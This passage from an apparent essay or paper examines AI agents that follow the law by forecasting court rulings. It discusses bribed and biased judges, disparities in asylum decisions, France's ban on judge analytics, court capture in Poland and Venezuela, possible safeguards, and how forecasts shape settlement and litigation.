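The store in the *Williams* case won in the trial court and then, in 1964, in the first appeals court, whose judges strongly condemned its conduct but found no law that allowed them to refuse enforcement. It lost in the next court up. An agent that correctly forecast either of the first two rulings would have reclaimed the goods, while one that correctly forecast the third would have had good reason not to.

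The choice of court therefore favoured one side, and most of the other settings a forecast needs would too. Many people sued over consumer debts never come to court, and the creditor wins by default. An agent that learned from these results would conclude that almost any clause was enforceable. Stores often write into their contracts which state's law applies, so an agent that accepted this without question would let the store's lawyers choose the law. A forecast dated to the day of the act would have helped the store in 1963, when the law in Washington still favoured it, while one dated to the final ruling would have helped Williams. The threshold also shifts losses between stores and customers, since a high one lets the store take more goods. A low one lets customers keep more, but stores that lose money as a result may stop lending to poor customers, who would then lose out too.

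Forecasting what actual courts will do lets designers avoid one controversial choice, the method of interpretation. Kolt and colleagues list this among the decisions involved in aligning an AI with legal rules. An AI could follow a statute's wording, for example, or its purpose. A forecasting AI instead predicts what judges will do with whatever methods they use. This is an advantage, since Americans argue about interpretive method nearly as fiercely as about morals.

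The AI does not have to settle the other matters either, because a legislature or regulator could do it, partly by borrowing existing rules about jurisdiction and appeals. This would keep the AI's moral judgment out of the forecast, but only because people had already made some moral judgments.

### Why defer to courts at all?

A designer could have an AI forecast what a bishop, a newspaper's readers, or the developer's own ethics board would say about a contract. Those forecasts would be just as factual as a forecast of a court's ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for preferring the law on grounds of political legitimacy.

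O'Keefe and colleagues think it is reasonable to worry that developers will impose their own values through AI, because the people who develop it are a small and unrepresentative group. In early 2024, Google tried to make the pictures generated by Gemini more diverse. Gemini then drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943, and refused to draw white couples although it would draw couples of other races. Many people concluded that Google's employees were imposing their politics on users. O'Keefe and colleagues also think that an AI that simply does what its user wants is too dangerous. They want a constraint that is stricter than obedience and more legitimate than the developer's own values. They argue that the law is the best candidate, because in a republic it has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. In the United States, a bill must pass bodies chosen by different electorates,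 and independent judges can strike down the resulting law if it violates the Constitution.

They add that law has some practical advantages over ethics. People largely agree on where to find the law, and legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims. Unlike ethics, law also has an established procedure for settling disagreements about what it means.

Most of these points support deferring to legislatures. Only those about judicial review and settling disputes support deferring to judges in particular. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks writes, in a textbook that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. A company's forecasting model is neither appointed by voters nor answerable to them. At best, it has the authority of the judges it forecasts, and only when its predictions are correct.

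The argument from legitimacy is itself a moral argument about who may settle disagreements between people who have to live under the same rules. Someone who thinks a country's elections are rigged will reject the argument for that country. But it requires much less agreement than a theory of fair lending would, and people who disagree about lending can still accept it. O'Keefe and colleagues allow that AI agents might do their own moral reasoning and that law alone may not constrain them enough, and they do not claim that the argument removes ethics from AI.

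If judges deserve deference because they apply enacted law independently, a judge who sells rulings deserves none. An agent that consults courts on this basis therefore has a reason to leave some of what judges do, such as selling rulings, out of its forecasts.

### The dilemma

Suppose that three judges share a court's contract cases equally. Two of them would each refuse to enforce the store's clause with a probability of 60 per cent. The third would do the same if she were honest, but she takes money from the store and always enforces it. The actual-court forecast is

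(0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.4

or 40 per cent, while a forecast that ignores the bribe is 60 per cent. An agent with a threshold of 50 per cent would reclaim the goods on the actual-court forecast and refuse on the other. By paying one judge, the store has changed what every agent using this forecaster treats as lawful. It could do the same with a judge who was prejudiced or loyal to a party, if it could get its cases in front of one.

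An idealized forecast avoids this, but someone has to tell the forecaster what to remove. Nearly everyone would remove the bribe. A designer who wanted to remove every improper influence on a ruling would need a theory of which influences are proper. Dworkin and the positivists disagree about that, and forecasting was supposed to let an AI obey the law without settling their dispute.

A forecast may also leave things out without anyone having decided that it should. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which professional judges were more likely than law students to rule for a sympathetic defendant, and less likely to be influenced by the relevant precedent. A GPT model reasoned formalistically and did not behave like the judges even when the researchers prompted it to. The researchers speculated that its developers had trained it to respect the rule of law, or that it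 had naively accepted the "official story" that judges follow the law and do not make it. A developer who asked such a model to forecast an actual court's decision might get something closer to a forecast of an idealized court's.

How serious the dilemma is depends on how many influences a designer can exclude by looking up facts.

### A bribe, a prejudice, a party and a philosophy

Bribery is the easiest case because federal law makes it a crime for a judge to take a bribe, and a designer can read the statute without any view about why bribery is wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid an agent to assume that it could bribe or intimidate judges or jurors, hide evidence illegally, commit perjury, or persuade the president to pardon it. Most of these are crimes. Asking for a pardon is lawful, but a pardon only spares the offender punishment and does not make the act legal, so it is irrelevant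 to a forecast of whether the act was legal.

Even when the influence on a judge is money, the facts don't always settle whether to remove it. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the head of a coal company had spent about $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court. The judge then voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the company. Nobody proved a bribe, but the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge should have stepped aside because the risk of bias was too great. A designer who wants to remove the influence of campaign money would have to judge how much risk is too much, or forecast how the Supreme Court would judge it.

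American law also forbids racial bias in judging. The Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws, and federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons". But excluding an influence does not always determine what the forecast should be without it. Suppose that a court protects 70 per cent of white customers from clauses like the store's, but only 50 per cent of black customers in otherwise identical cases. A forecaster that ignores race must give both groups the same figure, but the law does not determine whether it should be 70 per cent, 50 per cent or something in between. Evidence about the judges might help if it showed that they were too lenient with one group or too harsh with the other. But showing this would require a correct result for comparison, so someone would have to decide when such clauses really are unconscionable.

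People also disagree about what counts as racial bias. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a black man sentenced to death in Georgia relied on a statistical study indicating that killers of white victims were much more likely to receive death sentences than killers of black victims. The Supreme Court upheld his sentence, again by five votes to four, because he had not shown that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. A designer who removed only the bias that American courts forbid would probably have to leave such a disparity in the forecast, and removing it would mean relying on a broader idea of equality than the Court's.

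Party loyalty is harder still. The code of conduct for federal judges says that they should not be "swayed by partisan interests", so the rule is again easy to find, but it is much harder to tell who is breaking it. A judge who upholds a regulation because her party's leaders want it upheld has acted improperly. If another judge upholds it because of the beliefs about government that led her to join the party, most lawyers would see nothing wrong. A model trained on votes cannot distinguish the two judges. If a designer removed everything that correlates with party, the forecaster would lose much of its information about how each judge reads statutes and would probably become much less accurate. Leaving everything in would be awkward too, especially in states such as Texas, where judges run for election as party candidates.

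There is no rule to look up on whether a forecast should include a judge's sincere moral philosophy. Suppose a judge believes, after long reflection, that nobody can freely agree to terms they do not understand, and so regularly refuses to enforce small print. An inclusive positivist can say that the law required her to apply a moral test and she did. Raz would say that she was using discretion the law gave her. Dworkin would count her philosophy if it belongs to the best justification of the law as a whole, and would otherwise say she made a mistake. Caputo notes that lawyers still argue about how far rulings depend on justice, policy, or considerations they think less suitable. A designer cannot avoid the argument by removing every judge's philosophy from the forecast, because there is no fact about how a judge with no moral views would apply the word "unconscionable".

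### Can the law supply its own list?

A positivist can reply that designers do not need a theory, because lawmakers have already written down which influences are improper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law*, positivists hold that social facts determine the law. If so, social facts also determine the rules about judging, such as bribery statutes, judicial oaths, codes of conduct, and rules about when a judge must step aside. An idealized forecast would then predict how the court would rule if its judges obeyed these rules. It would still include any influence the rules do not forbid, including the judge's philosophy. Federal judges making an *Erie* guess do something similar when they ignore a state judge's willingness to take bribes.

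This reply works better than the dilemma suggests, because it deals with bribes and open prejudice and gives the designer a clear default for everything else. But some of the rules themselves contain moral words. For example, a federal judge must step aside where their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". The agent could also forecast how courts would apply this rule, but the judges who apply it may have the same prejudices and loyalties. On the Supreme Court, each justice generally decides for themselves whether to step aside. The reply also depends on the legal system having decent rules. In South Africa under apartheid, statutes required courts to treat people differently according to race, so a designer who removed only what the law forbade would have left much of the racial discrimination in. Removing that discrimination would have been right, but the designer would have had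 to make a moral judgment to do it.

Dworkin would probably have answered that nobody can draw up the list from the statutes alone. On his view, you have to know what justifies a rule against improper influence to know how far it extends. Perhaps a bribe is wrong because each party is entitled to a decision based on principles that the court would apply to anyone. If so, whether campaign spending or party loyalty is wrong for the same reason is a question about that principle, which research into social facts can't answer.

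In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited skill and time and decides each case by finding the principles that best justify the law as a whole. An idealized tribunal becomes more like Hercules as its designer removes more biases, errors and gaps in knowledge. Hercules has never decided a real case, so a forecaster has no rulings of his to learn from and could predict his decisions only by working through his reasoning, including the moral part.

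The Hercules argument seems decisive against a tribunal with no faults, but it has much less force against one from which the designer has removed only a few. Lawyers who disagree about why bribery is wrong all agree that a bribe should not affect a ruling. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a particular result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Designers could remove only the influences on which there is agreement of this kind, which would leave moral philosophy in place. They would remove bribes and open racial prejudice, as well as party loyalty where there was direct evidence of it, such as a message from a party official telling the judge how to rule.

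### The neutrality that is left

An agent built this way is neutral about the moral question before the court. It does not need its own view on whether the store's clause is unconscionable, and if its forecasts are good, replacing it with an agent of the opposite moral outlook would not change the answer. But the agent is not neutral about who should settle the question, how much risk of illegality is acceptable, or which influences on a judge are corrupt, because it carries out its designers' decisions on those matters.

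This neutrality is weaker than the forecasting approach seemed to promise, but it still matters. An AI that used its own idea of fairness would make a moral decision about every contract it handled, and the store and its customers would struggle to tell what that idea was. The designers make only a few general decisions, before they know which customers will gain or lose, and a legislature could make the same decisions in public. However, an agent that is neutral in this sense will reproduce the moral views of the judges it predicts. If most of them see nothing wrong with taking back five years' worth of furniture over an unpaid stereo, the agent will take it back.

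When people cannot agree on whether an influence is proper, the forecaster can sometimes give one figure with the influence and another without it. If both figures fall on the same side of the threshold, the agent will act the same way on either one, so nobody has to settle the disagreement. If they fall on opposite sides, like the 40 and 60 per cent in the example of the three judges, the agent can refer the question to a person, who will at least know that it is a moral one.

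## What if the courts are biased or captured?

Two people with very similar cases can get opposite rulings because a clerk sent them to different judges. Some of the best evidence comes from *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), which analysed 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 US immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. Courts assigned nearly all cases at random, so differences between the applicants can hardly explain the gap. Location also mattered. Chinese applicants won 7 per cent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 per cent in Orlando, although both cities come under the same federal appeals court. That comparison is weaker, because different kinds of applicant may live in the two cities, but Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors knew of no reason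 why Orlando should attract so many more genuine claims.

Recent figures look similar. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research organisation that analyses US government records, compared judges' decisions over the six years to August 2025. Its report *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) gives a range from 4.8 to 97.1 per cent for judges in San Francisco, and from 2.6 to 92.4 per cent in New York. These raw rates probably overstate the judge's effect, since some judges hear more cases from detained applicants or from particular countries. The Miami figures are better evidence because they compare applicants of one nationality.

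Even if judges differ, knowing which judge will hear a case may not help a forecaster much. Guillaume Zambrano's *The Judge Variable* tests this on French appeal rulings about whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano chose these cases because French law lists factors for the judge to consider but does not rank them. He trained a separate model on the rulings of each of 13 presiding judges and a general model on nearly 12,000 rulings by other judges, then tested both kinds on the 13 judges' cases. With one standard statistical method, the model trained on a judge's own rulings did better for all 13, with an average F1 score of about 85 out of 100 against 79 for the general model. With two other methods, it did better for nine of the 13.

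The gain is real but modest, and smaller than the paper's headline comparison of 92.85 with 82.63 suggests. Those two scores come from different sets of cases, and the higher one rests on 63 rulings by a single judge. Most of the 13 judges also sat in different cities, so their models may have learned local habits. Zambrano used a language model to extract the facts from the finished rulings, so each judge's way of describing the facts may also have helped the predictions.

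### What is the law before anyone knows the judge?

Suppose an AI agent in an asylum office must approve every claim that meets the legal test. A Colombian woman applies, and her case could go to either of two judges, one with a 5 per cent chance of granting her asylum and the other with an 88 per cent chance. If each judge is equally likely to get the case, the chance that a court would find her entitled to asylum is 46.5 per cent. An agent that rejects claims with a chance below 20 per cent would not reject hers. But if it waited until a clerk had assigned her case to the stricter judge, the chance would be 5 per cent and it would reject her claim.

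An asylum applicant's lawyer would want to know which judge will hear her case, but the choice of judge has no bearing on whether she is entitled to asylum. The AI agent should therefore average its forecast over all the judges who could hear the case. It would then treat similar applicants alike, and its principal would gain nothing by timing a decision to get a friendly judge.

Averaging does not correct a prejudice that all the judges share, or show who is right when they disagree. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding fairly while many other judges are too strict, in which case the average is too low. Someone also has to choose which judges to include. For the Chinese applicants in the 2007 study, the average grant rate was 7 per cent among Atlanta's judges and 47 per cent nationally. An agent with a 20 per cent threshold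 would reject a typical claim on the first figure and approve it on the second. The national average seems the better choice because asylum law is federal, though it gives Atlanta's applicants a better chance than they have in their own court.

An agent that averages across judges also applies a fixed rule where the court's outcome depends on which judge is assigned. Suppose that three judges in ten would always grant a particular kind of claim and the other seven would always reject it. If judges are assigned at random, the court grants about 30 of every 100 such claims. An agent that approves any claim with at least a 20 per cent chance of success would approve all 100, while one that requires 40 per cent would reject them all. Both agents are more consistent than the court, but their approval rates are far from the court's.

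### France's ban on predicting individual judges

In France, using judges' names to forecast their decisions could be a crime. Article 33 of a 2019 justice reform forbids reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Deputies from President Emmanuel Macron's party proposed the wording in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Offenders face up to five years in prison, according to ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. Zambrano adds that the fine can reach €300,000.

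A government inquiry into publishing court decisions online had warned about the profiling of judges. One witness, the blogger pommedeterresautee, recalls in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that the inquiry feared litigants would shop for favourable courts and people would campaign against individual judges. It also feared the public would lose trust in the courts if outcomes seemed to depend on who was judging. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, and McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions* reports that the Council was also concerned about litigants choosing their judges. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019) traces the ban partly to a machine-learning comparison that had found large discrepancies between asylum judges. Critics thought the ban far too broad, and the same article objects that it also covers ordinary legal scholarship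 on how a particular judge reasons.

Zambrano complied by replacing each judge's name with an unrelated seven-letter word and keeping the real names separate from the outcomes. This works for studying whether judges differ, but it would not work for predicting a named judge's ruling next week, because the forecaster would need to know which code word stood for that judge.

A law-following agent can work within this restriction, because it should be averaging over judges anyway and Zambrano's results suggest that leaving out the name lowers accuracy by only a few points. But the ban covers any reuse that has the *effect* of predicting a judge's practices, and a model trained on full judgments without the names might still identify a judge from the court, date and style. Zambrano mentions an experiment in which Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted European human rights rulings with 65 per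 cent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone, so a developer could not assume that a model would ignore such clues.

More seriously, the ban hides evidence of bias. Nobody in France may publish reports like TRAC's on named judges. A designer who wanted to exclude corrupt judges from an idealized forecast would have trouble identifying them, and it would be harder to notice if a group of new judges always ruled for the government that appointed them.

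### When a government replaces the judges

The US immigration courts show how quickly the average decision can shift when the judges change. Immigration judges work for the Department of Justice, so an administration can hire and dismiss them much more easily than other federal judges. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, about 38 per cent of the number employed just before. *How firing 57% of the bench remade SF's immigration court* (Cottrell, 2025) reports that 11 of 12 fired judges in San Francisco had granted asylum or other relief in more than 90 per cent of their cases. Judges in San Francisco and nearby Concord denied 26 per cent of asylum claims in the last months of Joe Biden's presidency, and 54 per cent from February to August 2025, according to *Under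 Trump, Bay Area immigration courts deny asylum claims at soaring rates* (Varian, 2025). The San Francisco court had closed by May 2026 (Rodriguez, 2026, *San Francisco immigration court shuts down after purge of judges*). In June 2026, judges across the country denied 94 per cent of asylum claims.

The dismissals explain only part of the fall in the grant rate. The national rate had already fallen from over 50 per cent to 32 per cent under Biden. TRAC also followed 130 judges who stayed on the bench from 2021 to 2026, and three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims at the end than at the start. New policies and different cases may have contributed, and some judges may have feared for their jobs. A designer who left the new judges out of the average would therefore still get a much lower forecast than in 2021, and would not know how much of the fall was improper.

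These judges were never independent of the executive, so "capture" may not be the right word. In Poland, by contrast, the government took control of a court that was supposed to restrain it.

### Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal decides whether statutes comply with the constitution. It has 15 judges, whom the lower house of parliament elects for nine-year terms. In October 2015, just before losing an election, the governing majority elected judges to five seats. Three of the seats fell vacant before the new parliament met, and two fell vacant afterwards. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five judges. In December the new majority, led by the Law and Justice party, elected five other judges, and Duda swore them in. The Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had been entitled to fill the first three seats but not the other two, which meant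 that three of the new judges held seats that had already been lawfully filled.

One of the three later sat on a panel that rejected a complaint by Xero Flor, a lawn turf grower that wanted to challenge a rule limiting its compensation for crop damage by wild animals. In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the judge's presence meant the panel was not a "tribunal established by law", and that Poland had violated the company's right to a fair hearing. The Tribunal responded that November by ruling that this right conflicted with Poland's constitution to the extent that it allowed the European court to review the election of the Tribunal's judges.

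The EU's Court of Justice went further in case C-448/23, which the European Commission brought after the Tribunal rejected the primacy of EU law in two 2021 rulings. In December 2025 the Court held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because of irregularities in the appointment of the three judges and the Tribunal's president.

An AI agent that forecast the Tribunal's rulings would have changed how it treated people long before then. In October 2020 the Tribunal struck down the provision that allowed abortion for severe foetal abnormality, which had been the ground for nearly all legal abortions in Poland. The ruling took effect on 27 January 2021. The hospital treating a woman known in court papers as M.L. cancelled the abortion she was due to have the next day, and she travelled to the Netherlands instead. An agent managing the hospital's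 appointments would also have cancelled hers. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Poland had violated her right to respect for private life, because the Tribunal's bench had included the irregularly appointed judges.

Leaving the irregular judges out of the forecast would not have saved the appointment. Thirteen judges took part in the abortion case and only two dissented, so at least eight of the ten who held their seats lawfully were in the majority. By then, Law and Justice had filled most of the other seats as earlier judges' terms ran out. A party that stays in power long enough can lawfully fill a court with friendly judges, and a forecaster that checks only whether each judge was properly elected will not detect this.

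### Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal

In 2004 President Hugo Chávez's supporters in Venezuela's National Assembly enlarged the Supreme Tribunal of Justice from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with allies. Ten years later Antonio Canova González and three other Venezuelan lawyers published a review of more than 45,000 of the tribunal's rulings and found none against the government. A forecaster could have scored close to 100 per cent on disputes with the state by always predicting that the state would win. Its probabilities would also have been well calibrated, so its developers would not have detected the court's bias from the usual tests of a forecasting model.

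After the presidential election of July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing the count from each polling station. The opposition published copies of tally sheets from most of the voting machines, which showed its candidate had won easily. Maduro asked the Tribunal to review the election, and in August it upheld his victory. Suppose the council had used an AI agent to process the results and ordered it to certify the total and keep the local counts secret. The chance that the Tribunal would condemn this was close to zero, so a forecasting agent with any ordinary threshold would have obeyed.

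### How control of a few judges reaches every agent

Suppose a government orders banks to freeze the accounts of opposition groups. A final court of three judges would hear any challenge, and each judge, deciding independently, has a 70 per cent chance of holding the order unlawful. The probability that at least two of them do so is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78 per cent. Every bank's agent refuses to freeze the accounts, whether its threshold is 20 or 50 per cent.

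The government then replaces one judge with a loyalist who will always uphold the order. The court will now strike it down only if both other judges vote against it, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49 per cent. Agents with a 50 per cent threshold start freezing accounts. When the government replaces a second judge, the probability falls to zero and all the other agents start freezing accounts too. In practice judges influence one another and share views, so the figures would differ, but two loyal judges out of three would still be enough to uphold the order.

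This can happen before the court hears a case. If the forecaster takes account of who sits on the court, the agents change their behaviour as soon as the appointments are included in its data. A forecaster that used only the text of past rulings would react more slowly, which would be an advantage here.

A government that captures a court today still depends on thousands of bank clerks, police officers and civil servants to carry out its orders, and some of them will resign, delay or leak documents. AI agents that share a forecaster would all comply at once. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects most AI agents to run on a handful of models, so their legal behaviour will be highly correlated even across different organisations. He also warns that AI enforcement could give authoritarian governments more power to suppress dissent. The forecasting approach would make this danger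 worse, because a government that captured the courts could easily redirect agents it does not own.

O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar problem in courts that nobody has captured. As AI agents do more important work, people will put more pressure on the judges whose rulings guide the agents. Even if every judge resists that pressure and acts in good faith, the system would amplify one judge's unusual legal philosophy or honest mistake.

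### Four safeguards

One safeguard is the randomly drawn panel of district judges that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. They compare it with the three-judge panels that Congress requires for certain election cases, where public acceptance of the result matters especially. If a fraction c of the judges is captured, the chance that a panel of three has a captured majority is

3c² − 2c³

When one judge in ten is captured, the chance that a random panel of three has a captured majority is under 3 per cent. When four in ten are captured, it is about 35 per cent, and once more than half are, a random panel is more likely to be captured than a judge picked alone. Random panels therefore protect against a few bad judges but not against a government that has been appointing judges for years. They also decide only in the first instance, so if the losing side can appeal to a captured supreme court, an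 agent that forecasts the final ruling gains nothing from the panel.

An agent could also forecast the decisions of several courts and refuse to act, or ask a person, if any of them would probably condemn the act. A government would then have to capture all of them. But the courts of one country are rarely independent of each other, since lower judges usually have to follow the highest court and may depend on it for promotion. Foreign courts are harder to capture but apply different law. Each added court also makes the agent more likely to refuse a lawful act, because that court might wrongly condemn it.

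International courts have more authority than foreign ones, because states have agreed by treaty to obey them. Both European courts correctly identified the problem in Poland, but *Xero Flor* came more than five years after the irregular appointments, and C-448/23 came ten years after. Their rulings also did not replace the Tribunal's. M.L. won her case, but the judgment did not restore the old abortion law. A captured court can also reject an international court's authority, as the Polish Tribunal did in 2021. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal did the same in 2008, after the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of dismissed Venezuelan judges. It declared that judgment unenforceable and urged the government to leave the treaty. The government announced its withdrawal in 2012. Many countries, including the United States, are not subject to any international court that can hear an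 individual's human rights complaint and give a binding ruling.

The most direct safeguard would be to test each court for independence before relying on forecasts of its rulings. Testers might check whether the judges were lawfully appointed, whether the government can dismiss them, and how often the government loses in court. Venezuela's Tribunal would have failed easily, but other courts are harder to classify. A government that takes good legal advice will win most of its cases even in an honest court, and a captured court can rule against the government in a few minor cases to appear independent. US immigration judges would fail on dismissal under any president. In Poland, testers would have to decide whether the Tribunal failed in December 2015, when three of its 15 judges had been irregularly appointed, or only when the party's appointees formed a majority.

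Once a court fails, the agent needs something else to follow, and it could use the law as it stood before the capture. In M.L.'s hospital, that would have meant keeping her appointment. The agent would have been following the better view of the law, but it would have put the doctor at risk, because a Polish doctor who performs an illegal abortion can go to prison for up to three years.

### Should an AI decide which courts to respect?

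All but the first of these safeguards require someone to decide whether a court's ruling counts. There is a good case against letting an AI make that decision. People obey courts they disagree with because otherwise the stronger side usually wins, and nearly everyone who loses an important case can find a reason to call the court biased. A company could adjust its agents to treat judges who ruled against it as biased. If an AI developer's model wrongly classified a supreme court as captured, millions of agents might stop obeying that court on the same day, which would itself be an attack on the legal system.

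The Polish case also shows how hard it would have been to tell at the time which side was capturing the court. Law and Justice said its opponents had tried to pack the Tribunal, and it was partly right, since the Tribunal itself held that the old majority had no power to fill two of the five seats. An AI asked in November 2015 could reasonably have named the wrong side.

These are strong reasons to leave the decision to people, but they do not show that agents should keep following a court no matter what happens to it. A legislature or treaty body could specify in advance what would count as a finding of capture, such as a ruling by an international court whose jurisdiction the country has accepted. The finding would come late, as it did in Poland, but agents would be acting on it rather than on their own suspicions. But a government that can capture its courts can often also change the legislation,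 or withdraw from the treaty as Venezuela did.

Designers could give agents a narrower discretion before any finding. An agent with strong evidence of capture could refuse to do something for the government that the earlier law clearly prohibited, but it could not take any new action based only on its suspicion. In Venezuela, it could have refused to certify an election without the local counts, and a human official would have had to certify it. The rule would not have helped M.L., who needed the hospital to act.

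## Can forecasts make themselves come true?

Developers check a forecasting model by comparing its forecasts with later rulings. The check is fair only if courts would have ruled the same way without the model. Even where the courts are honest, that may no longer be true once many people and AI agents rely on forecasts. These people and agents may avoid the acts that would have led to rulings, or settle the disputes that arise. Judges may read the forecasts too, and developers will train the next models on the resulting rulings.

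### Acts that never reach a court

Suppose that 1,000 times a year, in similar circumstances, lenders remotely disable the phones of borrowers who have fallen behind on their payments. Two per cent of these acts reach court, and judges rule about 12 of the 20 illegal. The lenders then hand the work to AI agents that share a forecaster and refrain from any act with more than a 50 per cent chance of being illegal. The forecaster puts the chance at 60 per cent, so every agent refrains. With no phones disabled, no borrowers sue and the number of rulings falls to zero.

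A few years later, some judges have retired and others have changed their minds, and courts would now condemn only 40 per cent of these acts. Under the old arrangement, people would soon have noticed, because judges would have condemned about eight acts in 20. If the true rate were still 60 per cent, a result of eight or fewer would occur only about one year in eighteen. Without rulings, the forecast stays at 60 per cent, and the agents keep refusing to do something they would do if they knew the current rate. A threshold of 50 per cent treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so the agents cause 600 units of loss a year by refusing, when acting would cause 400.

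The forecast has not strictly come true, because no court has confirmed it, but it has become impossible to refute. The developers might not notice this, because agents still perform only the acts with low forecasts, and the forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on those.

Court rulings correct the opposite mistake. If the forecast is 40 per cent and the true figure rises to 60 as judges' views harden, the agents carry on, borrowers sue, and 20 rulings a year reveal the change. Mistakes that make agents too cautious therefore last longer than mistakes that make them too bold, and over time agents would probably follow a stricter law than judges would apply. Cautious people already have this effect to some extent, but their lawyers give them different advice and some of them take the risk, whereas agents that share a forecaster all stop together.

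### Disputes that settle

When a dispute does arise, the two sides usually go to trial because they disagree about who will win. Take a claim for $100,000 on which each side would spend $15,000 at trial. A plaintiff who thinks she has a 70 per cent chance expects to gain $55,000 from a trial and will not settle for less. If the defendant puts her chance at 30 per cent, he expects a trial to cost him $45,000 and will not pay more. Now give both of them a forecast of 50 per cent that they believe. She will accept anything above $35,000 and he will pay up to $65,000, so they can settle. In general, they have room for a deal when

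(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × value of claim < combined trial costs

The best evidence that forecasts work this way comes from Mexico's largest labour court. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff gave the parties in live cases personalised predictions of the outcome, and settlement rates nearly doubled. The parties' own expectations had left much room for improvement. VoxDev, a site for research on development economics, reports that when the researchers asked each side for its chances of winning, the two answers added up to almost 150 per cent, so their estimates of the worker's chances were nearly 50 points apart. The predictions helped only when the worker was there to receive them, which suggests that private lawyers were not passing the information on. Stiglitz cites another experiment, in which Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett found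 that forecasts of legal outcomes brought people's beliefs about a case closer together.

The parties may not need to see a forecast to settle. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* analyses an economic model in which either side can buy a forecast that removes most of the uncertainty about who would win. A party that bought a favourable forecast would show it to the other side, so the other side would infer from silence that the forecast was bad. Since both sides would learn the result either way, they settle without paying for the forecast. They buy it only if they start with different beliefs about the case.

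Settlement is often good for the people involved, and Sadka and colleagues find that most of the Mexican workers seem to have gained. But it changes which cases judges decide. The classic account is Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Each side estimates the strength of the case with some error. When the facts are far from the legal borderline, both sides can make large errors and still agree about who would win, so they settle. Close to the borderline, small errors lead them to opposite conclusions, and they go to trial. Priest and Klein inferred that litigated disputes are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. They also predicted that under certain conditions plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard.

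Klerman and Lee (2025) report in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that nearly all later models and a large body of evidence support the first claim, but most other models do not support the 50 per cent figure. Steven Shavell replied to Priest and Klein in 1996 with a simple model in which any win rate is possible (Gelbach 2016). Even the original article's predictions are unclear, since Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, distinguish six hypotheses that one could plausibly find in it. The first claim matters more for a forecaster, because a model that learns from rulings learns mostly from disputes that the parties found hard to predict.

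Stiglitz used his Supreme Court model to test Priest and Klein's theory. Earlier studies counted wins, but a 50 per cent win rate could come from a mixture of hopeless cases and certain ones. He looked instead at his model's forecasts for the 2024 term, few of which were close to certain. They averaged 65 per cent rather than 50, which he attributes to the justices' habit of taking cases they want to reverse. He concludes that the results largely support the theory. The average was lowest in criminal procedure, at 54 per cent, which the theory allows for because defendants there have more to lose than prosecutors.

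This is weaker support than it seems. A forecaster that has little information about a case will give it a probability close to the average, so it would also have found few sure losers. The model also had the transcripts of oral argument, which the parties did not have when deciding whether to settle.

### The cases that would change the law

Courts change the law when somebody brings them a case that looks weak under the existing law. Stiglitz worries mainly that accurate forecasts will lead people to settle or drop these cases. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ended legal segregation in public schools. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case for the black families, had doubted that a majority of the justices would abandon the doctrine of "separate but equal". Stiglitz thinks a model trained on earlier rulings would probably have forecast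 a defeat. He is more concerned about ordinary cases, because he believes most legal change happens in them, when a judge finds that an old rule does not quite fit new facts.

A settlement also produces no published reasons. Stiglitz cites research by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler on American state courts, which found that judges were issuing fewer rulings on electronic consumer contracts and so developing the law on them less. He expects forecasting to slow legal change, not stop it, and he accepts that this partly comes with the benefits, since every settlement saves a trial. He also describes a possible correction, in which forecasts based on fewer opinions would get worse, the parties would misjudge more cases, and courts would have more to decide. But he sees no guarantee that the system would stabilize at a healthy level.

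The cases that remained might also favour one side. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that parties who go to court often, such as lenders and insurers, care about the rule a case will establish as well as the money at stake. They can settle the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fight those likely to produce a good one. An accurate forecaster would help a lender tell these cases apart. A borrower with a single dispute, however, has little reason to turn down a decent offer for the sake of future borrowers. A model trained on the resulting judgments would learn that lenders usually win.

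### Judges who see the forecast

In a March 2026 talk that Stiglitz quotes, Chief Justice John Roberts worried that a judge might need "a great deal of courage" to rule against a confident algorithmic prediction. Judges who rule as a model predicts make the model look accurate.

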